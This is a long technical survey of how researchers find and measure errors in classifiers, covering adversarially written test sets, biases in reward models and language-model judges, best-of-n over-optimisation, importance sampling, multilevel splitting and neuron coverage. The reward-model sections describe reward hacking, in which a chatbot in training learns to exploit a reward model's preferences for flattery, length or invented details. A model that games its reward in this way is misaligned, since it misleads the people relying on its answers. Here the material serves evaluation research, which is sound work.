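The first two rounds used only Wikipedia, so the last row gives the fairest comparison with them. Errors became harder to find, but most of the improvement came between the first and second rounds, when the researchers changed the type of model as well as the training data. Between the second and third, when they mainly added data, the confirmed error rate on Wikipedia passages fell only from 8.1% to 6.9%. Other people confirmed only about half of the apparent errors in the second and third rounds, so unchecked counts would have greatly exaggerated the number of failures, as with the image generators.

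Retraining fixed some of the errors that people had found, but they could still find many new ones. The RoBERTa model for the second round got 19.3% of that round's test items right, below the 33% expected from guessing, because the researchers had chosen items that such models got wrong. After training on other statements from the round, it reached 44.3%. Workers then wrote a third set against the retrained model, which scored 20.4% on it, and further training raised that to 44.4%. Accuracy on two ordinary inference tests hardly changed.

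The kinds of error also changed. Reasoning about numbers and dates appeared in 38% of the first-round items that the researchers analysed and 10% of those from the third round. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) describes this kind of shift as expected, because a model trained on the first round's errors should get better at numbers, and writers should then settle on other kinds of input that the new model gets wrong.

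Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the procedure into a public website for several tasks. People tried to write inputs that a current model would get wrong, other people checked the results, and researchers could retrain the model and start another round. Confirmed errors made up 33.2% of the examples for language inference, 33.7% for question answering, 35.0% for judging whether a text is positive or negative, and 43.9% for hate speech. Kiela and colleagues warn that the rates may not be comparable across tasks because the target models and interfaces differed. The inference rate is also much higher than the 9.5% that Nie and colleagues reported over their three rounds, even though those rounds seem to have supplied nearly all of *Dynabench*'s inference examples. The two projects probably counted differently.

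The hate-speech task gives better evidence that retraining helped. Its first model was trained on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements. Over four rounds, trained analysts then wrote statements meant to fool it and its successors. For about half of the entries in the last three rounds, they also made a minimal edit that reversed the correct label. These pairs show whether the model responds to the words that make a statement hateful or only to words that often appear nearby. The models' error rate fell over the rounds. The last model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, and outperformed the models in HateCheck's original results.

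These error rates describe models from 2018 to 2021, but people have continued to write such tests for newer ones. For *GRACE* (2025), expert writers composed questions that reveal their clues one at a time. The writers could see which sentences made a question harder for models and revise the question, and editors checked that people could still answer it. *GRACE* compares the models' confidence with how early people can answer. Its score penalizes a model especially heavily for being confidently wrong when people don't know the answer either, since a user would then be unlikely to notice the mistake.

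### Bias from the target model and the writers

A test set built from one model's errors is biased against that model, as ImageNet-A was against ResNets, and the same can happen when people write the inputs. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that such tests reward developers for building models that are different but not better. The tests also leave out anything the original model could already do, so a new model's score doesn't drop if it has lost one of those abilities.

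The items in Adversarial NLI were hard for nearly every model, but hardest for the target, the model their writers were trying to fool. RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT on ordinary inference tests. But after both had trained on the first two rounds, BERT got 33.4% of the third round's items right, while RoBERTa, the target for that round, got only 20.4%. Phang and colleagues tested 18 models that had trained only on ordinary data. Most did no better than guessing on the second and third rounds, and RoBERTa did markedly worse than guessing. Phang and colleagues call their evidence limited because only two of the 18 models had been targets.

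Writers' habits can also distort a test. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) studied this by asking 741 people to write questions about short Wikipedia passages. They randomly assigned each person to try to fool BERT, to try to fool another model, ELECTRA, or to write questions without a model. Writers in the first two groups earned a bonus for each question the model got wrong, and five wrong answers in a set doubled their pay.

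The groups wrote different questions. Of 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT, 587 began with "what" and 50 with "when". Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 416 began with "what" and 148 with "when". BERT may have been good at finding dates, in which case writers who wanted the bonus would have learned not to ask for them. A test made from the questions that fooled BERT would be a poor measure of how well another model handles dates.

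Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests. On 9 of 12 other question sets, however, BERT did significantly better after training on the ordinary questions than after training on the adversarial ones.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that one round of writing was too few, so for *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) they ran 20. Three groups wrote statements about the same ten passages. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and the third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group produced 11,000 statements. The researchers then trained models on each group's statements and tested the models on about 980 new statements, which experts had written without a model.

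For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements was the most accurate. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the third group's statements made 26% fewer errors than that model. The third group also used more varied vocabulary and sentence structure. This suggests that repeated retraining can push writers beyond the first few methods they try, which the injury project may have failed to do. But the training and test statements were about the same ten passages, and three of the researchers had written roughly two-thirds of the original test, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar texts.

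Other methods reduce the bias more directly. Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test set, so that a model could not benefit from learning their style. The fully trained RoBERTa scored 49.7% on these writers' items and 53.7% on the whole test. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible, though four percentage points may reflect some reliance on style. Kiela and colleagues recommend keeping the tests from earlier rounds alongside ordinary tests and targeting several different models at once, though they concede that nobody can target models that don't exist yet. They also found that writers produced more varied sentences when they edited a real product or service review than when they started from scratch.

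Bowman and Dahl still see a use for human search, and suggest occasional competitions that compare how hard it is to find valid errors in each of several systems. Each system faces a new search, so none gains an advantage by avoiding another model's mistakes. The injury study made a similar comparison by timing how long contractors took to find errors in each classifier. A competition still has to give every system equally skilled searchers, which the study tried to do by assigning the classifiers at random.

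## Reward models and language-model judges compared with people

A reward model reads a question and an answer, then gives the answer a score meant to predict how much people would like it. A language-model judge is a chatbot that researchers ask to choose the better of two answers or decide whether a single answer is good. Both act as classifiers when they choose between two answers, and their error set contains the pairs where people would choose the other one.

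Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the standard formula for turning two scores, s_A and s_B, into a prediction:

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the model predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time.

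Developers train chatbots with reward models and rank them with language-model judges, so an error in either can affect many other systems. During training, a chatbot tries many answers and learns to give more of the kinds that score well, including some that score well only because the reward model overrates them. Researchers call this reward hacking. Training a chatbot therefore amounts to a search for the reward model's errors, even if nobody intends one, whereas the contractors who attacked the injury filter looked for its errors on purpose.

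### Agreement on fixed sets of answers

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 language models as judges on 1,994 answers to questions, many of them about documents. Three experts and the models each compared every answer with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. Thirty-six models passed the first test, a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Because a judge that always scores too low can still correlate perfectly with people, the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa (κ) between each model and each expert. Pairs of experts had an average κ of 0.801.

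Twenty-seven models entered the top tier, which required an average κ no more than one standard deviation below the human average. Four of them were more than one standard deviation above the human average, which Han and colleagues say could mean either greater reliability or oversimplified judgements. Following the majority can also raise a model's κ above the human average, as with image classifiers.

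The number 27 depends on the cut-off, since allowing 1.96 standard deviations would have admitted 33 models. The standard deviation came from only three pairs of experts. The task was also fairly easy to judge, because a model given the reference answer mainly has to check whether two texts agree. Many judges have to rate answers when no reference exists.

For more subjective tasks, the usual way of comparing judges with people can favour the judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in three software-engineering benchmarks. Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one pooled label, such as the median, then compare the judge's agreement with that label to the agreement between individual people. Pooling removes much of the random variation in the ratings, so the judge has a steadier target than the people do.

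The fairer comparison uses a human noise ceiling, which here is each person's agreement with the median of the others. In one benchmark, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. A held-out student scored 0.40 against the median of the other eight, while the judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.28 against the pooled label. The judge seemed to do better than the students when its score was compared with their agreement with each other, which was 0.23.

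A simple model shows that pooling alone could produce a gap of this size. Suppose each rating combines a view that all raters share with independent noise, and any two raters correlate at r. One rater then correlates with the average of k others at

kr / √(k + k(k − 1)r)

With r = 0.23 and k = 8, this gives 0.40, the same as the measured value, although the study used medians and α instead of averages and correlations.

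The readability result removes the judge's apparent lead but does not prove that the students were better, because the difference between 0.28 and 0.40 was not statistically significant. The evidence across the three benchmarks is stronger, since the best judges from the original studies scored below the held-out people in all nine comparisons.

Judges can appear to outperform people on items that divided the human raters, because selecting items for disagreement lowers the measured human agreement. On the code summaries to which all three people gave different scores, GPT-4-turbo reached an α of 0.41 to 0.45 for judging content, while the people's agreement was close to zero. To test whether the selection explained this gap, the researchers put one person in the judge's place and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That person had a similar lead, so the gap was not evidence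 that GPT-4-turbo judged better than people.

Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on the original judge. Each beat it in at most four of the nine comparisons, and their readability scores were between 0.17 and 0.19. Even on summaries that all three people gave the same content score, the models reached only 0.52 to 0.68. Human disagreement can't explain those errors, so they are the best place to look for a failure region. The newer models used prompts written for older models, and better prompts might have raised their scores.

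### Pairs that differ in one feature

A judge's average agreement with people doesn't show what leads it to the wrong choice. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore made counterfactual pairs, in which two answers to the same question differ mainly in one of five features: length, list formatting, technical jargon, flattery or vagueness.

To make each pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, for example by making it longer, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original. Any other changes GPT-4o tends to make when rewriting should appear in both, so they are less likely to explain why a model prefers one rewrite.

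Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and their majority choice counted as the human judgement. Paid online participants judged the pairs for four of the features, and three of the researchers judged those for vagueness because the questions required expert knowledge. The researchers tested four reward models and three language-model judges, which disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations overall.

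The gap between models and people varied greatly by feature. Reward models chose the answer with lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, so few of these choices were errors. Reward models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. The language-model judges chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

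The researchers exaggerated the features on purpose, so the 39.4% is not an error rate for ordinary answers. Some of it also comes from disagreement among people. The study measured human agreement by scoring a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people choosing at random would average 75%, or slightly less if some answered "tie". The actual figures were 71.9% for length and 74.1% for flattery, so the majority verdict on any single pair was not very dependable. Comparing how often people and models chose the longer answer across all pairs is more informative, because individual differences partly cancel out.

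People agreed most often on vagueness, at 85.7%, and reward models went against them on more than half of those pairs. This seems to be the reward models' clearest failure, but the rewriting may have changed more than vagueness. In the published example, the vague answer is also a list of labelled topics, while the specific one is ordinary prose. In the example for length, the longer answer adds facts about the type and duration of exercise, which some readers might find useful.

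The training data may explain some of these preferences. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. A reward model can learn such a tendency and apply it too strongly. After further training on pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was marked as worse, the reward models disagreed with people 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, still found biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence in five newer, high-quality reward models.

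Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, used real answers instead of rewritten ones. From a public collection of about 140,000 comparisons in which people had chosen between two chatbots' answers, they took 1,000 of the pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models agreed with people on an average of 32.8% of these pairs, ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%, when guessing would give 50%.

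This selection makes the models look worse than they would on typical pairs. If people usually prefer the longer answer, even a model that weighted length correctly would do worse than usual on pairs where they prefer the shorter one. The large differences between the five models are harder to explain by selection, since all of them judged the same pairs.

Liu and colleagues then edited the final layer of each reward model to reduce the influence of seven features chosen in advance, which raised the average to 50.8%. They limited the edits so that accuracy on ordinary preference data could fall only slightly. But people didn't prefer the longer answer in any of the 1,000 pairs, so testing on these pairs can't show whether the edits overcorrected.

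### Searching for biases automatically

A list of features chosen in advance leaves out biases that nobody has thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model suggest the features instead. They gave it a set of answers with a reward model's scores, and it proposed features that were more common in the high-scoring answers. Another language model edited answers to add or remove each feature. The search kept the features that raised the reward but that Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged unfavourably. It then generated variations on them and repeated the process.

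The search targeted Skywork-V2-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time. It covered 20 topics and found 17 candidate biases in seven of them. Ten of these passed statistical tests on new questions for both the reward model and the judge.

One of the ten was a preference for three spaces between words. The search that found it started from a spelling mistake in a sampled answer. It first tested adding spelling mistakes and then repeated words, and both lowered the score. Next it tested extra spaces, which raised the score. In the last round, the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. Someone listing likely biases would probably not think of this one.

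More worryingly, when users asked about events that had never happened, adding specific false details raised the score by an average of 2.52 points. By the formula above, that difference corresponds to a prediction that people will prefer the version with the false details 93% of the time, but the judge preferred it in 15.6% of comparisons.

The search can only start from features that appear in some of the sampled answers. Wang and colleagues tested only one family of reward models. They also point out that a chatbot may never learn to exploit a bias such as triple spacing, because it would hardly ever write that way to begin with.

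In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to explain why one answer scored higher than another. They tested each explanation by adding the feature it named to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower that one's. They then used the results to train the explainers further. On 300 new pairs, 38–48% of the trained explainers' suggestions passed both tests, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o. More than half failed at least one test, so a developer shouldn't rely on an explanation without checking it.

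The researchers applied the method to 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B and found six possible biases, including padding, more formal wording, repeating the user's details and adding precise-looking estimates of uncertainty. Training the reward model against these biases raised its accuracy on a test of reward hacking from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training it on the same amount of general data raised its accuracy to 76.2%, so most of the gain may have come from the additional data.

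Both projects used language models instead of people to decide which features were undesirable. Some users may like an answer that repeats their details, in which case the reward model's preference for it is correct, even if the judge labels it undesirable. As with controversial images, a search will miss any error that the judge and the reward model share, such as overrating flattery, which makes these errors harder to notice.

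### Choosing the highest-scored of n answers

In best-of-n selection, a chatbot writes n answers to a question and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a random search for a high-scoring answer and warns that a larger n can make the reward model's errors easier to find.

Suppose 90% of a chatbot's answers are ordinary, with a true quality of 5, and 9% are good, with a quality of 8. The reward model scores all of these correctly. The remaining 1% are bad, with a quality of 2, but some feature of them leads the reward model to score them 10. Best-of-n selection picks a bad answer whenever the n answers include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Otherwise it picks a good answer if there is one.

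| Answers to choose from (n) | Chance of picking a bad answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.32 | 5.24 |
| 4 | 4% | 6.11 | 5.80 |
| 16 | 15% | 7.74 | 6.55 |
| 64 | 47% | 8.95 | 5.15 |
| 256 | 92% | 9.85 | 2.46 |

Selection helps at first because good answers are more common than overrated ones. True quality peaks at n = 17 and then falls while the score keeps rising, a pattern called over-optimisation. With 64 answers to choose from, the selected answer is slightly worse on average than one picked at random. A test on random pairs would barely reveal this, because the reward model would misorder only 2% of all pairs, or 11% of the pairs whose answers differ in quality.

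*Whether or Where?* (2026) explains this in general terms by proving that the effect of adding one more answer to a set of n depends mainly on how true quality changes near the top 1/n of scores. At n = 64, this is the top 1.6%, where most answers in the example are bad.

True quality can rise or fall as n, the number of sampled answers, grows. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models selection by comparing the highest-scoring correct answers with the highest-scoring incorrect ones. If the scores are normally distributed, incorrect answers can score highest at large n when their scores vary widely enough, even if their average score is lower. With other distributions, the selected answer keeps improving as n grows.

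Gao, Schulman and Hilton first measured over-optimisation in 2022, and *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites them for the effect of increasing n. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measured over-optimisation again with 8,192 answers per question and reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a separate "gold" score to stand in for true quality. The study fitted the largest true gain from selection with a curve that rises with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases this term by only about 40%, so the gain grows slowly with more training data.

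The number of bad choices can also grow while average quality improves. In an experiment with 1,000 prompts from a set of film reviews, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) counted the unacceptable answers that the reward model rated as good. The count rose from 104 with one answer per prompt to 210 with 32, although the average true reward improved.

Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained two small chatbots with RM-Mistral-7B. The average length of Qwen3-4B's answers grew from 274 to 331 words, but their quality rating barely rose, from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. When Qwen3-4B was trained with the edited reward model instead, its answers averaged 285 words and were rated 4.53. The edit made the other chatbot's answers shorter and less flattering but didn't improve their quality rating. Claude Sonnet 5 gave these ratings, so it is unclear whether people would have noticed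 the same differences.

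## How much of a failure region a search has found

A search can prove that a classifier makes errors, but the search's attack success rate is not the classifier's error rate, as the face-verification experiments showed. A failed search is hard to interpret, because the classifier may make few errors or the search may have stopped too soon.

*Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two rates in fuzzing, which tests software by repeatedly altering an input and running the program on it. The bug detection rate is the long-run share of a tool's runs that trigger a bug, and the bug rate is the share of all inputs that do. Xu and colleagues grade each tool by how close its bug detection rate is to the bug rate. This grading suits a tool meant to estimate the bug rate, but a tool that deliberately concentrates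 on buggy inputs would get a worse grade. A tester who wants to find many errors and also know how common they are has to correct for the way the search picked its inputs.

### Importance sampling

Let P(x) be the probability of input x in normal use, and Q(x) the probability that the tester's procedure picks it. Let f(x) be 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. The tester draws n inputs from Q and estimates the error rate as

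μ̂ = (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

An input's weight is the ratio P/Q. If the procedure picks an input 50 times as often as it occurs in normal use, an error on that input counts as one-fiftieth of an error. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would average to the true rate over many repetitions, as long as every possible error has some chance of selection under Q.

Suppose 1% of the e-mails that a spam filter receives contain an invoice. The filter gets 5% of these wrong, but only 0.02% of the others. Its true error rate is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.02% = 0.0698%. A tester who suspects the invoices checks 10,000 e-mails, half of them with invoices, and finds the expected number of errors:

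| E-mails | Share in normal use | Share of the test | Weight | Errors found | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an invoice | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 250 of 5,000 | 5.00 |
| All others | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 1 of 5,000 | 1.98 |

The filter got 2.51% of the tested e-mails wrong, which is 36 times the true rate. The weighted errors add up to 6.98, and dividing by the 10,000 e-mails tested gives the true rate of 0.0698%. A random sample of the same size would contain only about seven errors.

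The single error among the other e-mails makes up more than a quarter of the weighted total, so the estimate would have changed a lot if the tester had found none or two. As a result, random sampling would need only about 1.7 times as many e-mails as this test to reach the same precision. If the filter made errors only on invoices, random sampling would need about 51 times as many. Importance sampling therefore saves a lot of work only when the tester's procedure covers nearly all the errors.

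### Learning where the errors are

The ideal Q would pick only errors, each in proportion to its probability in normal use, but a tester could build it only by knowing all the errors already. The cross-entropy method approximates it in rounds. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, applied it to language models that solve school arithmetic problems. They wrote nine templates with blanks for names and numbers, each with roughly 100,000 versions. In one, a juggler has some number of balls, a fraction of them are golf balls, a fraction of the golf balls are blue, and the model has to work out how many blue golf balls there are. The search works as follows:

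1. Give every value of each blank the same probability, draw a batch of problems and run the model on them.
2. Keep the problems that the model got wrong and give each its weight, P/Q.
3. For each value of a blank, calculate its share of the total weight, and move the value's probability a tenth of the way towards that share.
4. Draw a new batch with the new probabilities and repeat, for ten rounds in all.
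5. Mix the final distribution with the original one. If the original makes up 10% of the mixture, no weight can exceed 10.

For a value v, the third step is

new probability of v = 0.9 × old probability + 0.1 × (weight of errors with v / weight of all errors)

The second fraction in the juggling problem has 31 possible values, so each starts with a probability of 3.2%. If 2/7 accounts for 82% of the weighted errors, its probability rises to 11% after one round and about 55% after ten.

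The 82% is a real result for gpt-oss-20b, which calculated 2/7 of 84 as 12 in one published example. In a recipe problem, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's errors came from versions with one part water, where the model tended to convert unnecessarily between cups and teaspoons. In a third template, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's errors involved the number 35. In each case the researchers ran the model several times and counted the majority answer, which filters out most one-off mistakes.

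These groups have above-average error rates, but not every case in them is an error. The value 2/7 appears in one problem out of 31 but in 82% of the errors, so problems containing it have about 25 times the average error rate. Based on the published failure rates, that is still only around 1%.

Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling to get an equally precise estimate for Gemini on one template, but this was an exception. With the most votes per answer and the smallest share of the original distribution in the mixture, the median reduction over 17 combinations of model and template was about 4.6-fold, and one combination showed no reduction. The 156-fold reduction also depended on taking the majority of 16 answers, and it almost disappeared with four. With fewer votes, more of the errors are random and spread over many values, like the filter's errors on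 e-mails without invoices.

The estimates were precise enough to separate models that would tie on an ordinary test. On one template, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen failed on 0.0614% of problems and gpt-oss on 0.0254%, a 2.4-fold difference. Qwen and gpt-oss would each more likely than not make no mistakes on a test of 1,000 such problems. The ranking changed with the template. Gemini failed slightly more often than gpt-oss on this template, but on one about dice, Gemini failed on 0.34% of problems and gpt-oss on 2.55%.

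Another limitation is that if the first batch contains no errors, the probabilities stay the same and the next batch is just another random sample. Kim and colleagues found no errors in ten of the 27 combinations of model and template, at least when they used more votes, and could give only an upper bound on the error rate for those. The lowest rate they estimated was 0.017%, so the method has yet to measure a rate as low as 0.001%, which is what "five nines" (99.999% accuracy) requires.

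*Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019) proposes an algorithm that first analyses the network mathematically to find a region containing all the failures, along with many correctly handled inputs. The algorithm then uses importance sampling to estimate the failure rate, so it doesn't have to find the first error by luck.

The experiment did not test the cost or accuracy of human labelling, because the correct answer to every arithmetic problem came from a formula. If people mislabelled one item in a thousand, their mistakes would outnumber the errors of a model that fails on 0.03% of inputs. A tester could ask several people to check each apparent model error, but would also have to look for model errors that the first person had missed.

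### Splitting a rare event into stages

Importance sampling works less well when the input has many dimensions, such as the thousands of colour values in an image. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) instead uses multilevel splitting, which reaches rare errors through a series of more common events.

The method needs a score s(x) that shows how close an input is to an error. For a classifier, this can be the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one, so the input becomes an error when s reaches zero. With levels L₁ < L₂ < … < 0,

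P(error) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the last level)

Webb and colleagues began with 10,000 random inputs and kept the 1,000 with the highest scores. The lowest of these scores became the first level, L₁. They copied these inputs until they had 10,000 again and gave each copy 1,000 small random moves, undoing any move that took it below L₁ or outside the permitted range. They then kept the top tenth of the new inputs to set the next level, and repeated the process until the level reached zero. If five rounds each keep a tenth, and 3% of the next batch are errors, the error rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.03, or 3 in ten million. Random sampling would need more than three million inputs on average to find one error.

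One test of the splitting method used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier work had proved that the network could violate 172 of 500 safety properties. Random sampling with ten billion inputs per property missed the eight properties with the rarest violations, while splitting found violations of all 172. Both methods correctly found none for the other 328. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for random sampling. On larger image networks, the two methods agreed wherever errors were common enough for random sampling to work.

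Measuring error rates also uncovered a side effect of training a digit classifier to resist small changes. As training went on, changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, caused errors less often. But for changes of up to 0.3, the error rate began to rise again after about 20 passes through the training data. A test that only checks whether any error exists could have missed this rise.

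With the settings used for the collision network, each round of splitting runs the classifier about ten million times. That is too many inputs for people to label, so the tester has to know the correct label in advance or assume that every permitted change preserves it.

Splitting also stops and reports zero once its running estimate falls below a chosen minimum. It can therefore miss extremely rare errors, and it cannot detect those of the artificial classifier that is wrong only on fractions, because they have a total probability of zero. It may also miss a region if the score doesn't rise toward it, because the early rounds discard most low-scoring inputs.

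*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns a score from examples when no suitable one is available. A network converts each input into a list of numbers that separates known errors from correctly handled inputs, and the score measures how close a new input is to the known errors. The method was tested on 100 handwritten digits with random alterations. A million altered copies of each digit gave an average error rate of 0.403%. SCARCE's estimates averaged 0.402–0.403%, depending on how it measured closeness, while an older splitting method with a hand-made score gave 0.964%. The average error of its estimate for each digit was roughly 400 to 500 times smaller than the older method's, though it used about 50% more queries. This result shows that SCARCE is accurate at an error rate of about four in a thousand, which is high enough for random sampling to measure too.

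Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability of overestimating the true rate by a factor of 1/δ or more is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate is at least 20 times the true rate. Someone deciding whether a classifier is safe needs the opposite guarantee, that the true rate is not far above the estimate. SCARCE also needs labelled errors to start from, and it may give low scores to errors unlike them.

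### Mapping the region

An error rate doesn't reveal where the errors are or how many of them a search has reached. Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry (2026), in *ATLAS-AL*, treat this as level-set estimation, which means finding all the inputs whose score is above a threshold. Their method, ATLAS, fits a statistical model to the inputs tested so far. For any untested input, the model predicts a score μ, with an uncertainty σ. If the threshold is zero, the predicted probability that the input is a failure is

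P = Φ(μ/σ)

Here Φ is again the normal distribution function. With μ = −0.5 and σ = 1, for example, P is 31%.

ATLAS uses some queries for boundary sampling, which picks inputs with a predicted score near zero and high uncertainty, where a test is most useful for deciding which side of the boundary they are on. It uses others for interior sampling, which picks inputs that are likely to be failures but still uncertain, so that the results include more than borderline cases. It also reserves some queries for randomly chosen inputs, to learn where the model's predictions are wrong and correct them.

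Gibson and colleagues tested ATLAS on three mathematical functions, choosing each threshold so that failures made up 5% of the input space. Because they knew the whole failure set, they could measure recall, the share of that set that the fitted model classified as failures. The table compares ATLAS with two earlier methods that sample near the boundary. Each method had 650 queries, and AP2L had more for calibration.

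| Function | Dimensions | ATLAS | AP2L | TRLSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 10 | 64% | 14% | 59% |
| Rastrigin | 10 | 51% | 32% | 26% |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 79% | 11% | 58% |
| Ackley | 100 | 21% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Rastrigin | 100 | 19% | 15% | 0% |
| Rosenbrock | 100 | 41% | 4% | 0% |

ATLAS had the highest recall in every case, including the tests in 50 dimensions, but in 100 dimensions it missed between 59% and 81% of the failure set. Between 39% and 47% of the inputs it predicted to be failures were not. The conditions were also fairly easy, because 650 random inputs would already include about 33 failures.

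The correction step raised recall considerably. In a separate comparison in 100 dimensions, ATLAS without it had a recall of 9% on Ackley, 0.2% on Rastrigin and 5% on Rosenbrock. Using 50 of the 650 queries for correction raised these figures to 23%, 20% and 44%. Using more than 50 didn't help, since it left fewer for the search.

A search can have a high success rate and still identify little of the failure region. When a version of ATLAS sampled only the interior in 100 dimensions, 91% of its queries on both Rastrigin and Rosenbrock were failures. It found hundreds of failures, but its model recognised less than 1% of either failure set. A version that sampled only the boundary recognised 62% of the Rosenbrock failure set, more than the full method did, although only 22% of its queries were failures.

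Gibson and colleagues also used ATLAS to search the inputs of image generators for pictures that classifiers would label as a chosen wrong class. On the three targets in their main comparison, ATLAS succeeded for 95–100% of the class pairs and found an average of 115 to 203 errors per pair. Some rival methods found more errors, but ATLAS's covered the widest range of scores. A varied set of errors is better evidence than many near-copies of one, but nobody knows the complete error set of these classifiers, so recall, the share of all errors that the search found, can't be calculated. The search also assumes that each picture shows the class given to the generator, and people had confirmed only about a third of the errors in the earlier comparison of generators.

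### Neuron coverage

Software testers face the same problem and often measure the share of a program's code that their tests run. This is of little use for a neural network, which runs nearly the same code on every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. Its test generator is designed to raise this share. With a threshold of 0.75, the 10,000 standard test images of handwritten digits covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in three networks. *DeepTest* (2017) found that neuron coverage in self-driving networks varied with the steering angle they output, and recommended coverage as a guide to generating varied tests.

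One later, more detailed version divides the range of outputs each unit produced on the training data into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another, called boundary coverage, counts how often the tests push a unit outside that range.

High coverage doesn't mean that the tests have found any errors. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage on 5,000 texts that each language model had classified correctly. With a threshold of 0.25, these texts covered all of BERT's units, to three decimal places.

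Ren and colleagues then made two altered versions of the texts. One contained typing errors or word changes that left the model's answer the same, and the other contained similar changes that made it wrong. If coverage measured progress in finding errors, the second version should have raised it much more, but the average difference across models and types of coverage was only about 0.3 percentage points. For decoder-only models, the type used in most chatbots, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 points with the harmless changes and 22.1 with the harmful ones. For encoder-decoder models, the harmless changes raised it slightly more. Some differences were statistically reliable, but coverage rose mostly because the text was unfamiliar, whether or not the model got it wrong.

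Studies of earlier networks had raised similar doubts. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives its main finding in its title. In 2020 Harel-Canada and colleagues reported that increasing neuron coverage led to tests that found fewer defects and looked less natural. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) found coverage-guided searches less effective than gradient-based ones. But retraining on the errors from gradient-based searches did not repair the errors found through coverage, so coverage-guided search may still reach some errors that gradient-based search misses.

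Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object to judging coverage by errors at all. In ordinary software, a single test that exposes a bug usually runs less of the code than a large set of tests that all pass, so a test set can reveal many faults and still have low coverage. This is a fair objection to experiments that expect a set of errors to score higher than a set of normal inputs, and it also means that a coverage score can't stand in for the share of errors found.

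The same review identifies a basic flaw in Neural Coverage, a newer measure based on how much the units' outputs vary. Suppose two tests give a unit outputs of +10 and −10, a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so coverage falls although the tester has only added tests. The designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. In the review's experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

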